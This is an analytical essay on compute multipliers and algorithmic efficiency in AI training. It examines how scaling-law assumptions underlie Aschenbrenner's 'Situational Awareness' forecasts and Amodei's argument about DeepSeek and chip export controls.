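# The Compute-Multiplier View of Algorithmic Progress in Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner

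## What a compute multiplier is and how it was first measured (2017 to early 2024)

The compute-multiplier view of algorithmic progress measures better training methods on the same scale as more computing power. A method that reaches the same result with half the computation counts as a 2x improvement, the same as doubling the hardware. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes this view in his essay series "Situational Awareness" (June 2024), as does Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" (January 2025). Both multiply such factors together over years of progress. This assumes that an improvement is worth the same factor for a small model as for a very large one. Neither author states this assumption, and it may not hold.

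### The scaling law and the two ways to improve it

Training a language model means adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, until it predicts text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOPs; the largest runs of early 2024 used around 10^25. Loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. As compute rises, loss falls along a smooth scaling curve, and a power law fits that curve well:

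L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and A is a constant factor. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The scaling exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss, L − E, falls as compute grows. With α = 0.1, ten times more compute cuts L − E by about a fifth. Plotting L − E against C with both axes logarithmic gives a straight line with slope −α.

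Now take a new method with its own constants, L = E + A′·C^(−α′). E stays the same because it belongs to the data. Give the new method a budget C and ask what budget C_old the older method, the reference algorithm, would need to match it:

A·C_old^(−α) = A′·C^(−α′)

C_old = (A/A′)^(1/α)·C^(α′/α)

Dividing by C gives the saving:

f(C) = C_old/C = (A/A′)^(1/α)·C^(α′/α − 1)

This is the compute-equivalent gain function, and its value at any one budget is a compute multiplier. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, but they use C for the old method's budget, which changes the formula slightly without changing the concept.

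If the new method changes only the constant, then α′ = α, the power of C is zero, and f is a constant, m = (A/A′)^(1/α). The two lines on the plot are parallel, and the new method needs m times less compute at every scale. If the exponent rises instead, the lines diverge and the improvement is scale-dependent, with a multiplier that grows with C. For example, going from α = 0.10 to α′ = 0.12 makes f grow as C^0.2, so a 3x multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs becomes 30x at 10^25. The lines also cross at some scale, below which the new method is worse, so a researcher who tested it only on small models would reject it.

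Even when the exponent α doesn't change, a modest error in estimating it causes a large error in the multiplier, because the multiplier depends on 1/α. A 10% cut in the reducible loss is equivalent to using about 8x the compute if α is 0.05, but only about 2x if α is 0.15.

Effective compute is physical compute times the multiplier, so a run of 10^24 FLOPs with a method ten times as efficient as the reference counts as 10^25. The multiplier is the same at every scale if the two methods' scaling lines are parallel, but if they diverge, you have to say at which scale you measured it.

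### One accuracy level: Hernandez and Brown

The measurement Amodei later cited came from OpenAI. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) asked how little compute newer methods needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They trained mostly public re-implementations of later designs to 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and counted the operations each one needed. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes over the data, and each pass took half the operations.

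A 44x gain over seven years is a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or 2^(12/16) ≈ 1.68x a year. Amodei quotes this annual figure and guesses that the rate has since risen to about 4x. The 44x depends partly on how the models were trained. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x. Reducing the learning rate more smoothly often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by a factor of two to four.

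Hernandez and Brown fitted no scaling law, so they didn't examine whether exponents changed. Measuring at a single accuracy level gives the horizontal distance between two curves at one height, but doesn't show whether the gap widens at higher accuracy. A quick check at a harder level, the accuracy of a later classifier called ResNet-50, gave 10x in four years, a doubling every 17 months. This mildly supports a constant multiplier, but the reference had changed from AlexNet to ResNet, so this figure and the AlexNet figure don't describe the same pair of curves. Rates also differed by task. In machine translation, moving from an older design to the Transformer, the 2017 architecture on which modern language models build, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 61 in three years.

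The paper also contains an early use of effective compute. Amodei and Hernandez had estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 25x efficiency gain they had measured up to 2018, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this step speculative and thought 25x was probably too low. The calculation applies a factor measured at AlexNet's accuracy to far larger runs, so it assumes that the scaling lines are parallel, meaning the efficiency gain is the same at every scale.

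### Fitting a law to published models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) pointed out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that a rate of progress measured at a single performance threshold is unreliable. They calculated that the compute required to reach 60% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute required to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months. If the scaling lines of older and newer methods were parallel, the halving time would be the same at both levels. The difference doesn't prove that the scaling exponents changed, though, because an older method may level off before 88% and be unable to reach it with any amount of compute.

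They replaced the threshold with a statistical model of published ImageNet results. In logarithms, its effective compute is

α_1 + α_Year·(Year − 2012) + α_compute·log(compute)

The model includes the year as an added term, so a later date shifts the whole curve sideways. The coefficient on compute, which corresponds to the scaling exponent, is the same in every year. Under this assumption, Erdil and Besiroglu found that better algorithms halve the compute requirement about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. Because the model assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute requirement by the same factor at every scale, the estimate is not evidence that they do.

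They were aware of the problem. They compare it to choosing between two algorithms, one whose compute grows in proportion to the input size N but with heavy overhead, and one whose compute grows as N² with little overhead. The second needs less compute only on small inputs. They argue that good scaling matters more as models grow, even in designs that perform worse when small.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, carried the approach over to text. They collected about 231 usable models, published between 2012 and 2023 and scored on standard test texts from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. Their law splits compute into the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D (compute is roughly 6·N·D):

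L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff and D_eff are the actual N and D, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year. Most fits, including the main one, set E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it reliably. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is 0.45 orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) a year, close to the 0.5 that Aschenbrenner uses. The estimate covers only the main training run, not later additions such as prompting a model to reason step by step.

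Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the paper's most quoted number, a gain of about 22,000x. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000x, and they urge caution partly because gains depend on scale. For example, in 2022 DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that developers had been making models too large for the data they trained on. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting the balance gave a gain of 1.75x at the scale of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 4x at the scale of Google's much larger PaLM.

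The main model in the paper keeps the exponents fixed, but Ho and colleagues also tried versions that let them vary. One gave Transformers their own exponents. In another, all progress came from exponents changing over time, and this version predicted held-out models about as badly as one with no algorithmic progress. A third version combined changing exponents with sideways shifts. It predicted as well as the main model (both had an error of 0.0486), and nearly all the progress in it came from the shifts. They concluded that changing exponents had a negligible effect.

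This is evidence for parallel lines, but it is rather weak. The mixed version and the main version perform equally well, so the data don't favor either. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4×10^17 and 10^22 FLOPs, and according to the paper, quite different scaling laws look alike in that range. A smooth drift over the years also describes a single jump from one architecture to another poorly. The version with separate Transformer exponents describes such a jump better, and it predicted nearly as well as the main version.

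### Whitfill's objection

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a different weakness. The model of Ho and colleagues assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. But some are ahead of others, and a developer decides how much to train after seeing how well its methods work in small experiments. If developers with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes part of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good methods let a developer use less data, the regression overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

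Theory doesn't settle the direction of the error, but one comparison suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. Controlled experiments, in which the algorithm stays the same and only the scale varies, put the exponent on data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues get 0.04 from their historical models. The rate of progress is a ratio with this exponent in the denominator, so if the exponent is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high. In their fit, the yearly term for data is 0.036, and dividing it by 0.04 implies that better methods increase effective data about 2.5x a year. Dividing by 0.37 instead, with everything else unchanged, reduces that growth to 1.1x.

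Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already attributed the gap to the range of compute in their data. Still, one of the paper's co-authors later called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. The objection concerns the size of the multiplier and leaves open whether it is constant. Even if the lines were parallel, a lower rate would reduce the result of every later calculation that starts from "half an order of magnitude a year".

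### Early evidence on exponents

The direct way to test for parallel lines is to train two methods at many scales and compare the slopes. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu did this in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), before anyone was counting compute multipliers for language models. They trained networks on increasing amounts of data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For word prediction, they compared LSTMs, the standard networks of the time, which read text one step at a time, with a quite different recurrent design. Both had an exponent of 0.0656, to within about 1%. Changing the optimizer, the rule that updates the parameters, lowered the loss by about 5% but barely changed the slope. They concluded that better designs shifted the curve, and they found nothing that changed its steepness.

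Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, reached a similar view for machine translation, using training sets of half a million to 512 million sentence pairs. The same exponent fitted a standard Transformer, a Transformer with a different layout, and a hybrid with a Transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder. Multiplying the training data by a fixed factor, given by the same formula as m above, can therefore make up for a somewhat worse architecture. Bansal and colleagues don't know whether this holds for very different architectures, and even their hybrid uses a Transformer encoder. Training on machine-translated sentences instead of human ones did make the exponent clearly worse. This matters for the historical estimates because Ho and colleagues cannot separate better algorithms from better data.

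Both studies measure loss against the amount of data, but a compute multiplier requires loss measured against compute, and equal slopes on one axis don't guarantee equal slopes on the other. In the Baidu results, for example, two-layer and four-layer LSTMs improved equally fast with data, but the best model size grew faster for the four-layer network (as D^0.78, against D^0.69 for the two-layer one). If compute is proportional to model size times data, the exponents for loss against compute differ slightly, at about 0.037 for four layers and 0.039 for two.

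Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, measured loss against compute and found a larger gap. At Amazon, they trained LSTMs and Transformers on 23,000 hours of recorded speech to predict the next moments of audio. Both approached the same irreducible loss, as the derivation of f(C) requires, but with exponents of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but halving its reducible loss took 63.5 times as much compute, compared with 33.7 times for the Transformer. In the formula above, α′/α − 1 is 0.18, so the Transformer's multiplier grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute, and about twelvefold over six orders of magnitude.

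They report no error bars on the two slopes, and the result comes from one speech dataset, so the twelvefold figure illustrates what such a gap would do at scale. Ho and colleagues cited the finding as one of their reasons to distrust the 22,000x figure. Gundlach and colleagues repeated the comparison on text in 2025.

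## Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude (June 2024)

By 2024 the usual estimate of algorithmic progress was about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, and Aschenbrenner based a forecast on it in his essay series "Situational Awareness". He had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and he was launching an AI investment firm when he discussed the essays on a podcast (Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024). The first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues that by 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner adds up the growth in effective compute from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4, projects it forward, and expects a similar jump in ability, a method he calls "counting the OOMs".

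### The sum

GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, an increase of 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in four years. The long-run trend for the largest models is slower, about 0.5 OOMs a year, and Aschenbrenner expects another 2 OOMs by the end of 2027, possibly 3. Better algorithms add about another 0.5 OOMs a year. This figure includes only "within-paradigm" improvements, which give a better base model (the model after the main training run) for the same compute.

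| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 |

Four years at 0.5 OOMs a year would give 2 OOMs of efficiency between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Aschenbrenner allows for as little as 1 because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and because GPT-4 finished its main training run in 2022. For the years to 2027, compute and algorithmic efficiency each growing by 0.5 OOMs a year for four years add up to only 4 OOMs. His best guess of 5 fits if compute grows by 3 OOMs, or if you count the nearly five years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027.

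He leaves out of the total a third kind of progress, "unhobbling", his word for changes that release abilities a base model already has. For example, human raters liked a small model tuned on human feedback as much as an untuned one over 100 times larger. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason step by step, can be worth more than 10x compute on mathematics problems. Aschenbrenner says such gains are hard to put on the same scale as the rest, and his figures show why, since each holds for only one kind of task. The gains probably depend on model size too. Anson Ho suggests in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that feedback tuning and reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

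### The evidence for half an OOM a year

Aschenbrenner's best data come from ImageNet. Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time for ImageNet is equivalent to 0.4 OOMs a year, which he gives as roughly 0.5. Over four years, 0.4 OOMs a year compounds to a 40x saving and 0.5 to a 100x saving. For language models he relies on Ho and colleagues, and he warns that the error bars are wider and that leading labs no longer publish their efficiency gains. Both teams' main estimates assume parallel lines, so his figure of 0.5 depends on that assumption too.

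Aschenbrenner bases a rough estimate on API prices, which developers pay to use a company's model. These prices are a more recent but less direct measure. OpenAI charged about the same for GPT-4 at its release as it had for GPT-3, although GPT-4 was far more capable. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, the number of parameters grows by half as many OOMs as effective compute, and the cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its parameters. For example, if effective compute grew by 4 OOMs, the price should have risen by 2. It didn't, so better algorithms must have cancelled those 2 OOMs, which is half of the growth in effective compute.

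He calls this calculation very naive. A company can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, and some training improvements leave the parameter count unchanged. The same caution applies to his estimate that the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, fell nearly 1,000-fold in under two years. He multiplies a 20x fall from Google's Minerva to GPT-4 by a 30x fall from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gives 600x. Minerva reached its score by majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem, so nearly all of the 20x comes from making one attempt instead of 64. Aschenbrenner says that these figures concern inference, the running of a trained model, and may not carry over to training.

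Prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given benchmark score fell 5 to 10x a year, but algorithms accounted for only about 3x. That is close to 0.5 OOMs a year, though this figure is again for inference.

The rest of his evidence is a set of particular improvements. He values the Chinchilla correction at 3x or more. Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed Gemini 1.0 Ultra with "significantly less" compute. Google highlighted mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network, but Aschenbrenner gives no figure for the gain. He also cites a comparison in which small changes to the Transformer since GPT-3 together give a 6x gain. Multiplying this by Chinchilla's 3x gives 18x, or 1.3 OOMs, which is within his range of 1 to 2.

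### What adding OOMs assumes

Adding OOMs means multiplying factors. For two improvements with multipliers m₁ and m₂, the count is

log(effective compute) = log C + log m₁ + log m₂

This is correct only if neither multiplier depends on the compute C, and if the two methods used together save m₁·m₂.

Gains often overlap. Suppose one method halves the compute by removing duplicate passages from the training data, and another halves it by skipping passages the model can already predict. Together they would be worth 4x only if the second method could still halve the compute left after the first. But duplicates are easy to predict, so both methods would drop many of the same passages. Estimates of the long-run trend avoid this problem because they measure all improvements at once, but a product of separate gains, such as the 18x above, can count the same savings twice.

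Dependence on scale also distorts the trend. For example, an algorithm's gain might double with each tenfold increase in compute. In the notation of the scaling law, α′/α − 1 is then log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3, as when the exponent rises from 0.10 to 0.13. If a lab adopts this algorithm and then increases its compute by 3 OOMs, the gain grows by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, or 0.9 OOMs, so effective compute grows by 3.9 OOMs. Aschenbrenner's method counts 0.9 of these as algorithmic progress, although nobody has had a new idea since the lab adopted the algorithm. If compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, this takes six years, so the apparent progress is 0.15 OOMs a year, nearly a third of Aschenbrenner's trend.

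Crediting the 0.9 to the wrong cause doesn't affect the total while compute keeps growing at the old pace, but it can once that growth slows. Aschenbrenner expects spending on training to approach its limit by the end of the decade. He thinks algorithmic progress will then slow too, because research budgets can't keep growing so fast either. If part of that progress depends on scale, it would slow even with unlimited research budgets, because training runs would have stopped growing.

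### Scale dependence in the footnotes

Aschenbrenner knew that Chinchilla's gain depends on scale. He explains in footnote 17 that it is 3x at roughly GPT-3's scale and larger at larger scales. In footnote 18 he describes the 6x from small changes as a gain "at least at small scale". In footnote 22 he estimates the gain from a breakthrough like the Transformer at very roughly 10x but does not give a scale. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated that the Transformer's advantage over older networks is far larger at the frontier than in small models.

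Aschenbrenner includes none of this in his sum, which assumes a flat 0.5 OOMs of progress a year. For Chinchilla alone the omission is small, since going from 3x to 4x adds only 0.12 OOMs. It could be much larger for a new architecture. If a breakthrough gave a 10x gain in a small experiment and 1,000x in the largest training run, the sum would be off by 2 OOMs, which equals his entire best guess for algorithmic progress through 2027.

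In footnote 10, Aschenbrenner points out that performance has followed one consistent trend over more than 15 OOMs of effective compute. This is partly circular, because an efficiency estimate is the factor that brings a new model back onto the old curve. A plot of performance against compute times that factor will tend to show a single curve even if the exponents change.

### Training GPT-4 in a minute

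Aschenbrenner writes that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading lab in 2027 will be able to train a GPT-4-level model in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so this restates the 5 OOMs. With 1,000 times the compute, three months shrinks to 130 minutes, and a 100x algorithmic gain is needed to reach about one minute. He adds in a footnote that training 1,440 GPT-4-level models in a day may be more realistic, because it is difficult to split one training run across so many chips.

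That 100x has to hold at GPT-4's level of performance, so the 2027 method must match GPT-4 with a hundredth of the compute. The multiplier at the frontier is how much more compute the 2023 method would need to match the best model of 2027. The two multipliers are equal if the lines are parallel. Suppose instead that the gain is 100x for a frontier run with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, and that it halves with each tenfold reduction in compute. The new method then matches GPT-4 with only about 7 times less compute (a run that size is 3.84 OOMs below the frontier run, and 100/2^3.84 ≈ 7), and training a GPT-4-level model would take about 19 minutes.

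The multiplier at GPT-4's level can also be the larger of the two. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, reduces the compute needed to reach old levels of performance. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But distillation needs a better model to copy, so it doesn't help a lab train the best model in the world.

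### Two arguments that lean on the count

In the second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner asks what happens once AI systems can do AI research. He estimates that the chips available by then could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. If these automated researchers compressed a decade of progress at 0.5 OOMs a year into one year, algorithms alone would add 5 or more OOMs, a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He considers it conservative to assume that a millionfold increase in research effort would produce this tenfold speed-up. He thinks the most important bottleneck is limited compute for experiments.

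Part of his answer to the bottleneck assumes that multipliers stay constant, or at least predictable, as compute grows. He writes that researchers test ideas at small scale and extrapolate with scaling laws, and that the original Transformer needed only 8 GPUs for a few days. In the year he describes, a lab might do only one or two large training runs, each using several OOMs of gains found in small experiments. If a gain changes with scale, researchers could misjudge it from those experiments. And if part of the historical 0.5 came from ever larger training runs, more researchers wouldn't speed that part up. Aschenbrenner recognizes that extrapolating is difficult, and he hopes that automated researchers will build a science of predicting large-scale results from small ones.

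The other argument is about espionage. In a later "Situational Awareness" essay on security at AI labs, he argues that algorithmic secrets will soon matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster. He expects American labs to be years ahead of Chinese ones by default. At 0.5 OOMs a year, a two-year lead is equivalent to 10x more compute, and a four-year lead to 100x. He guesses that US export controls on chips raise the cost of compute for Chinese labs by perhaps 3x, so a leaked 3x algorithmic improvement would cancel their effect.

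A stolen method gives its full multiplier only if that multiplier holds at the thief's scale. If the gain is 100x on the American cluster and halves with each tenfold drop in compute, a lab with a tenth of the compute gets 50x. That's still a lot, so the argument holds even if the multiplier depends modestly on scale. But the secrets would then be more useful to labs with more chips, which makes the chip controls more useful than his comparison implies.

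He also has a reason that doesn't depend on the count. Labs are running out of internet text to train on, which he calls the data wall, and the secrets may include the way past it. Without them, he thinks, even far more compute wouldn't produce a better model. The older method's curve would flatten, so no finite multiplier would describe the difference. The data wall is also one of his main reasons for doubting his forecast. He told Patel that with existing data, even repeated, labs could reach at most about 100 times GPT-4's effective compute, which is two years of progress at his rate.

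### The forecast in late 2026

Physical compute has grown roughly as he expected. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth at 5x a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year, but the growth has been uneven. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, the tuning that follows the main run, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOPs. This is 1.1 to 1.8 OOMs above GPT-4, based on Aschenbrenner's estimated range for that model. He expected an increase of 2 to 3 OOMs over GPT-4 by the end of 2027.

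A one-year retrospective in June 2025 judged all parts of the count roughly on track. But its figure for algorithms, 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year, is shaky. The retrospective multiplied published savings to get a total of 3.5x to 10x, then spread that total over 15 months, although GPT-4 was already 27 months old. Over 27 months, the same savings come to 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year.

Most other estimates are higher than his 0.5 OOMs (3.2x) a year, but they vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about 6x for models that weren't distilled from others. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each fixed level of capability, and gives 16x to 60x. The GPT-4-in-a-minute claim needs a rate like this, since at 16x a year a 100x gain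 takes 20 months. But a few models can badly distort such rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute, which Epoch AI notes would imply an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Aschenbrenner and calculates growth in the same way. It multiplies 1.5x a year from better hardware, 2.5x from spending and 3x from algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10x a year, or one OOM.

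His prediction about secrets has been less accurate. He expected that a few American labs would pull far ahead and that open models, which anyone can download, would struggle. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which is partly AI-written, rates his prediction that open models would fade as his clearest miss. He had made an exception for the case in which the secrets leaked at once, so the miss doesn't show that they were worth little.

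Epoch AI reports that its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, much as Aschenbrenner had hoped unhobbling would allow.

But we can't tell from fast growth whether algorithms improved the constant or the exponent. Suppose compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year and new ideas with constant multipliers add 0.5, so effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year. Now suppose nobody has new ideas, but the method in use has an exponent 1.7 times that of the reference algorithm. Effective compute still grows by about 1.2 OOMs a year (0.7 × 1.7), and capabilities follow the same path.

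## Amodei's shifting curve and the DeepSeek argument (January 2025)

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025. It said training V3 cost about $6 million. As R1 drew worldwide attention, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%.

Some people concluded that US export controls, which keep the most advanced chips from China, had failed or backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers there are learning to get more out of limited computing power. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought DeepSeek's efficiency was roughly in line with the normal trend, and that cheaper training makes the controls more important.

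### Three dynamics

Amodei starts from three dynamics of AI development, the first of which is scaling laws. In his illustration, a $1M model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10M model 40%, and a $100M model 60%. He invented these numbers, but he thinks spending ten times as much may make the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's.

Compute multipliers are part of a dynamic Amodei calls "shifting the curve." With a 2x multiplier, the 40% score costs $5M instead of $10M, and the 60% score costs $50M instead of $100M. Amodei writes that every leading company frequently finds small multipliers (about 1.2x), sometimes medium ones (about 2x), and occasionally very large ones (about 10x). The companies put the savings into smarter models, so their training budgets keep rising.

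Amodei had already used the term "compute multiplier" in August 2023, when he told Patel that Anthropic uses it for architectural innovations that are equivalent to having more compute. He said that only staff who need to know about a given multiplier learn of it. His 2025 definition also includes ways to run a model more efficiently on the same hardware, and he adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect.

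Shifting the paradigm means changing what companies scale. Until 2023 this was mostly pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of internet text. In 2024 companies began to scale a later stage, reinforcement learning, which trains the model to reason step by step towards answers that a computer can check. Spending on this stage was still so small that raising it from $0.1M to $1M brought huge gains. The new stage has its own curve rather than shifting the old one sideways, and Amodei doesn't assign it a multiplier. Its value also depends on the pretrained model it starts from, and he says that several companies can build good reasoning models as long as that model is strong.

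### What 4x a year includes

Amodei's guess of 4x a year is well above Hernandez and Brown's 1.68x, partly because he thinks progress has sped up and partly because his figure includes more. The older figure covers only algorithms and, as he points out, leaves out efficiency and hardware. He also measures cost in dollars, and a dollar buys more FLOPs each year.

Amodei's guess of 4x a year includes hardware gains, while Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOMs (3.2x) a year does not. *From AGI to ASI* puts hardware gains at 1.5x a year, and removing them would leave 2.7x, or 0.43 OOMs. Part of this is still engineering that gets more operations per second from the same chip, which saves money but no FLOPs. Amodei's guess may therefore imply slightly slower algorithmic progress than Aschenbrenner's.

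Amodei was less careful two months later in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), where he repeated the 4x and mentioned only better algorithms as the cause. If algorithms account for all of the 4x, his rate is 0.6 OOMs a year, a little above Aschenbrenner's.

The mixture matters for the assumption of parallel lines. If a new chip does twice as many operations per dollar, every training run, large or small, costs about half as much. Cheaper hardware therefore gives a constant multiplier almost by definition, but a new architecture may not.

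### The coding example with a steeper curve

In Amodei's example the score S rises by 20 points for each tenfold increase in the budget C, in millions of dollars:

S = 20 + 20·log₁₀(C)

A 2x multiplier replaces C with 2C. This adds 6 points at every budget and halves the price of every score, so the new line is parallel to the old one. Now suppose that a different method also scores 20% for $1M, but gains 25 points per tenfold increase:

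S = 20 + 25·log₁₀(C)

| Score | Old method | With a 2x multiplier | With the steeper curve | Saving on the steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1M | $0.5M | $1M | none |
| 40% | $10M | $5M | $6.3M | 1.6x |
| 60% | $100M | $50M | $40M | 2.5x |
| 80% | $1,000M | $500M | $250M | 4x |

The saving at score S is 10^((S − 20)/100), so no single multiplier describes the method. One lab could test it at 40% and report 1.6x, while another could test it at 80% and report 4x, and both would be right. (Scores can't exceed 100%, so neither line can continue forever.)

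The multiplier also depends on whether you hold the score or the budget fixed. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that a year of progress gives you the same model for a quarter of the money, or a "4X better model" for the same money. The two multipliers are equal only if the old and new curves are parallel. With the steeper curve, reaching the old method's 60% costs 2.5x less. But spending the full $100M gives 70%, which would cost $316M with the old method, so the multiplier is 3.2x.

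Amodei leaves some room for such cases, writing that an innovation "typically" shifts the curve. He also calls the scaling-curve analysis "a bit oversimplified", because models have different strengths, which a single curve averages away. He doesn't discuss whether a multiplier changes with scale.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei objects to the common comparison between V3's $6M and the billions that US companies spend, because the $6M covers one training run, while the billions also pay for research and chips. He instead compares V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

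Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before Amodei wrote. With costs falling 4x a year, an equally good model should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less to train. V3 was worse than Sonnet by about 2x on the scaling curve, which halves the expected cost again. Using the upper figure of 4, a V3 that cost 8 times less than Sonnet would be "on trend".

Amodei's 8x is a little high by his own dates. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, and he puts it seven to ten months behind the US models. At 4x a year, that gap accounts for 2.2x to 3.2x, and his 2x for the difference in quality brings the total to between 4.5x and 6.3x. V3 would then have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $27M to $38M, rather than the $48M that 8x implies. Amodei gives Sonnet's cost only as "a few $10M's", so outsiders can't check his verdict that DeepSeek was on trend at best. He calls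 the 2x generous to DeepSeek, and a larger gap in quality would raise the threshold. Still, on any plausible reading of Sonnet's cost, V3 was within a factor of two or three of the trend.

Multiplying the two factors assumes that the old and new curves are parallel, because the 3–4x is the saving at Sonnet's quality and the 2x is the further saving from dropping to V3's quality. On the old curve in the example, a model with half the budget scores 6 points lower. On the steeper new curve, a 6-point drop reduces the budget by only 1.7x, so the combined saving is 7x instead of 8x. The error is small because the two models are close in quality. It could be much larger if you applied a multiplier from runs like these to the multi-billion-dollar runs that Amodei expects.

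He checks this estimate against prices. Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost developers about a tenth as much. That is a price drop of 6.3x a year, faster than his 4x, though prices also depend on profit margins.

Amodei describes V3's innovations as genuine and mostly about engineering. DeepSeek improved the handling of the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that saves a model from reprocessing earlier text. It also took the mixture-of-experts design further than before. Researchers later measured the gains from this design at different scales.

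### What a chip lead is worth

Amodei argues for export controls on the grounds that more chips produce a better model however far the curve has shifted. If an acceptable model used to cost a billion dollars and now costs $10 million, a billion dollars buys something much better. He concludes that keeping rivals from the billion-dollar model has become more important.

This only requires the curve to keep rising, but the slope determines how much a lead in chips is worth. On Amodei's illustrative curve, ten times the compute adds 20 points, both before and after a parallel shift. On the steeper curve it adds 25, so if multipliers grow with compute, his case is stronger than he made it. A method that mainly helps small runs could instead flatten the curve, so that ten times the compute adds only 15 points and the lead is worth less.

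The same curve fits his explanation of DeepSeek's success. The company reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and he guesses that the major US companies had two to three times as many. A 2.5x lead is worth only 8 points. But he expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. A lab with 50,000 chips would be 26 points behind one with a million. He argues that smugglers might be able to hide $1 billion in chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

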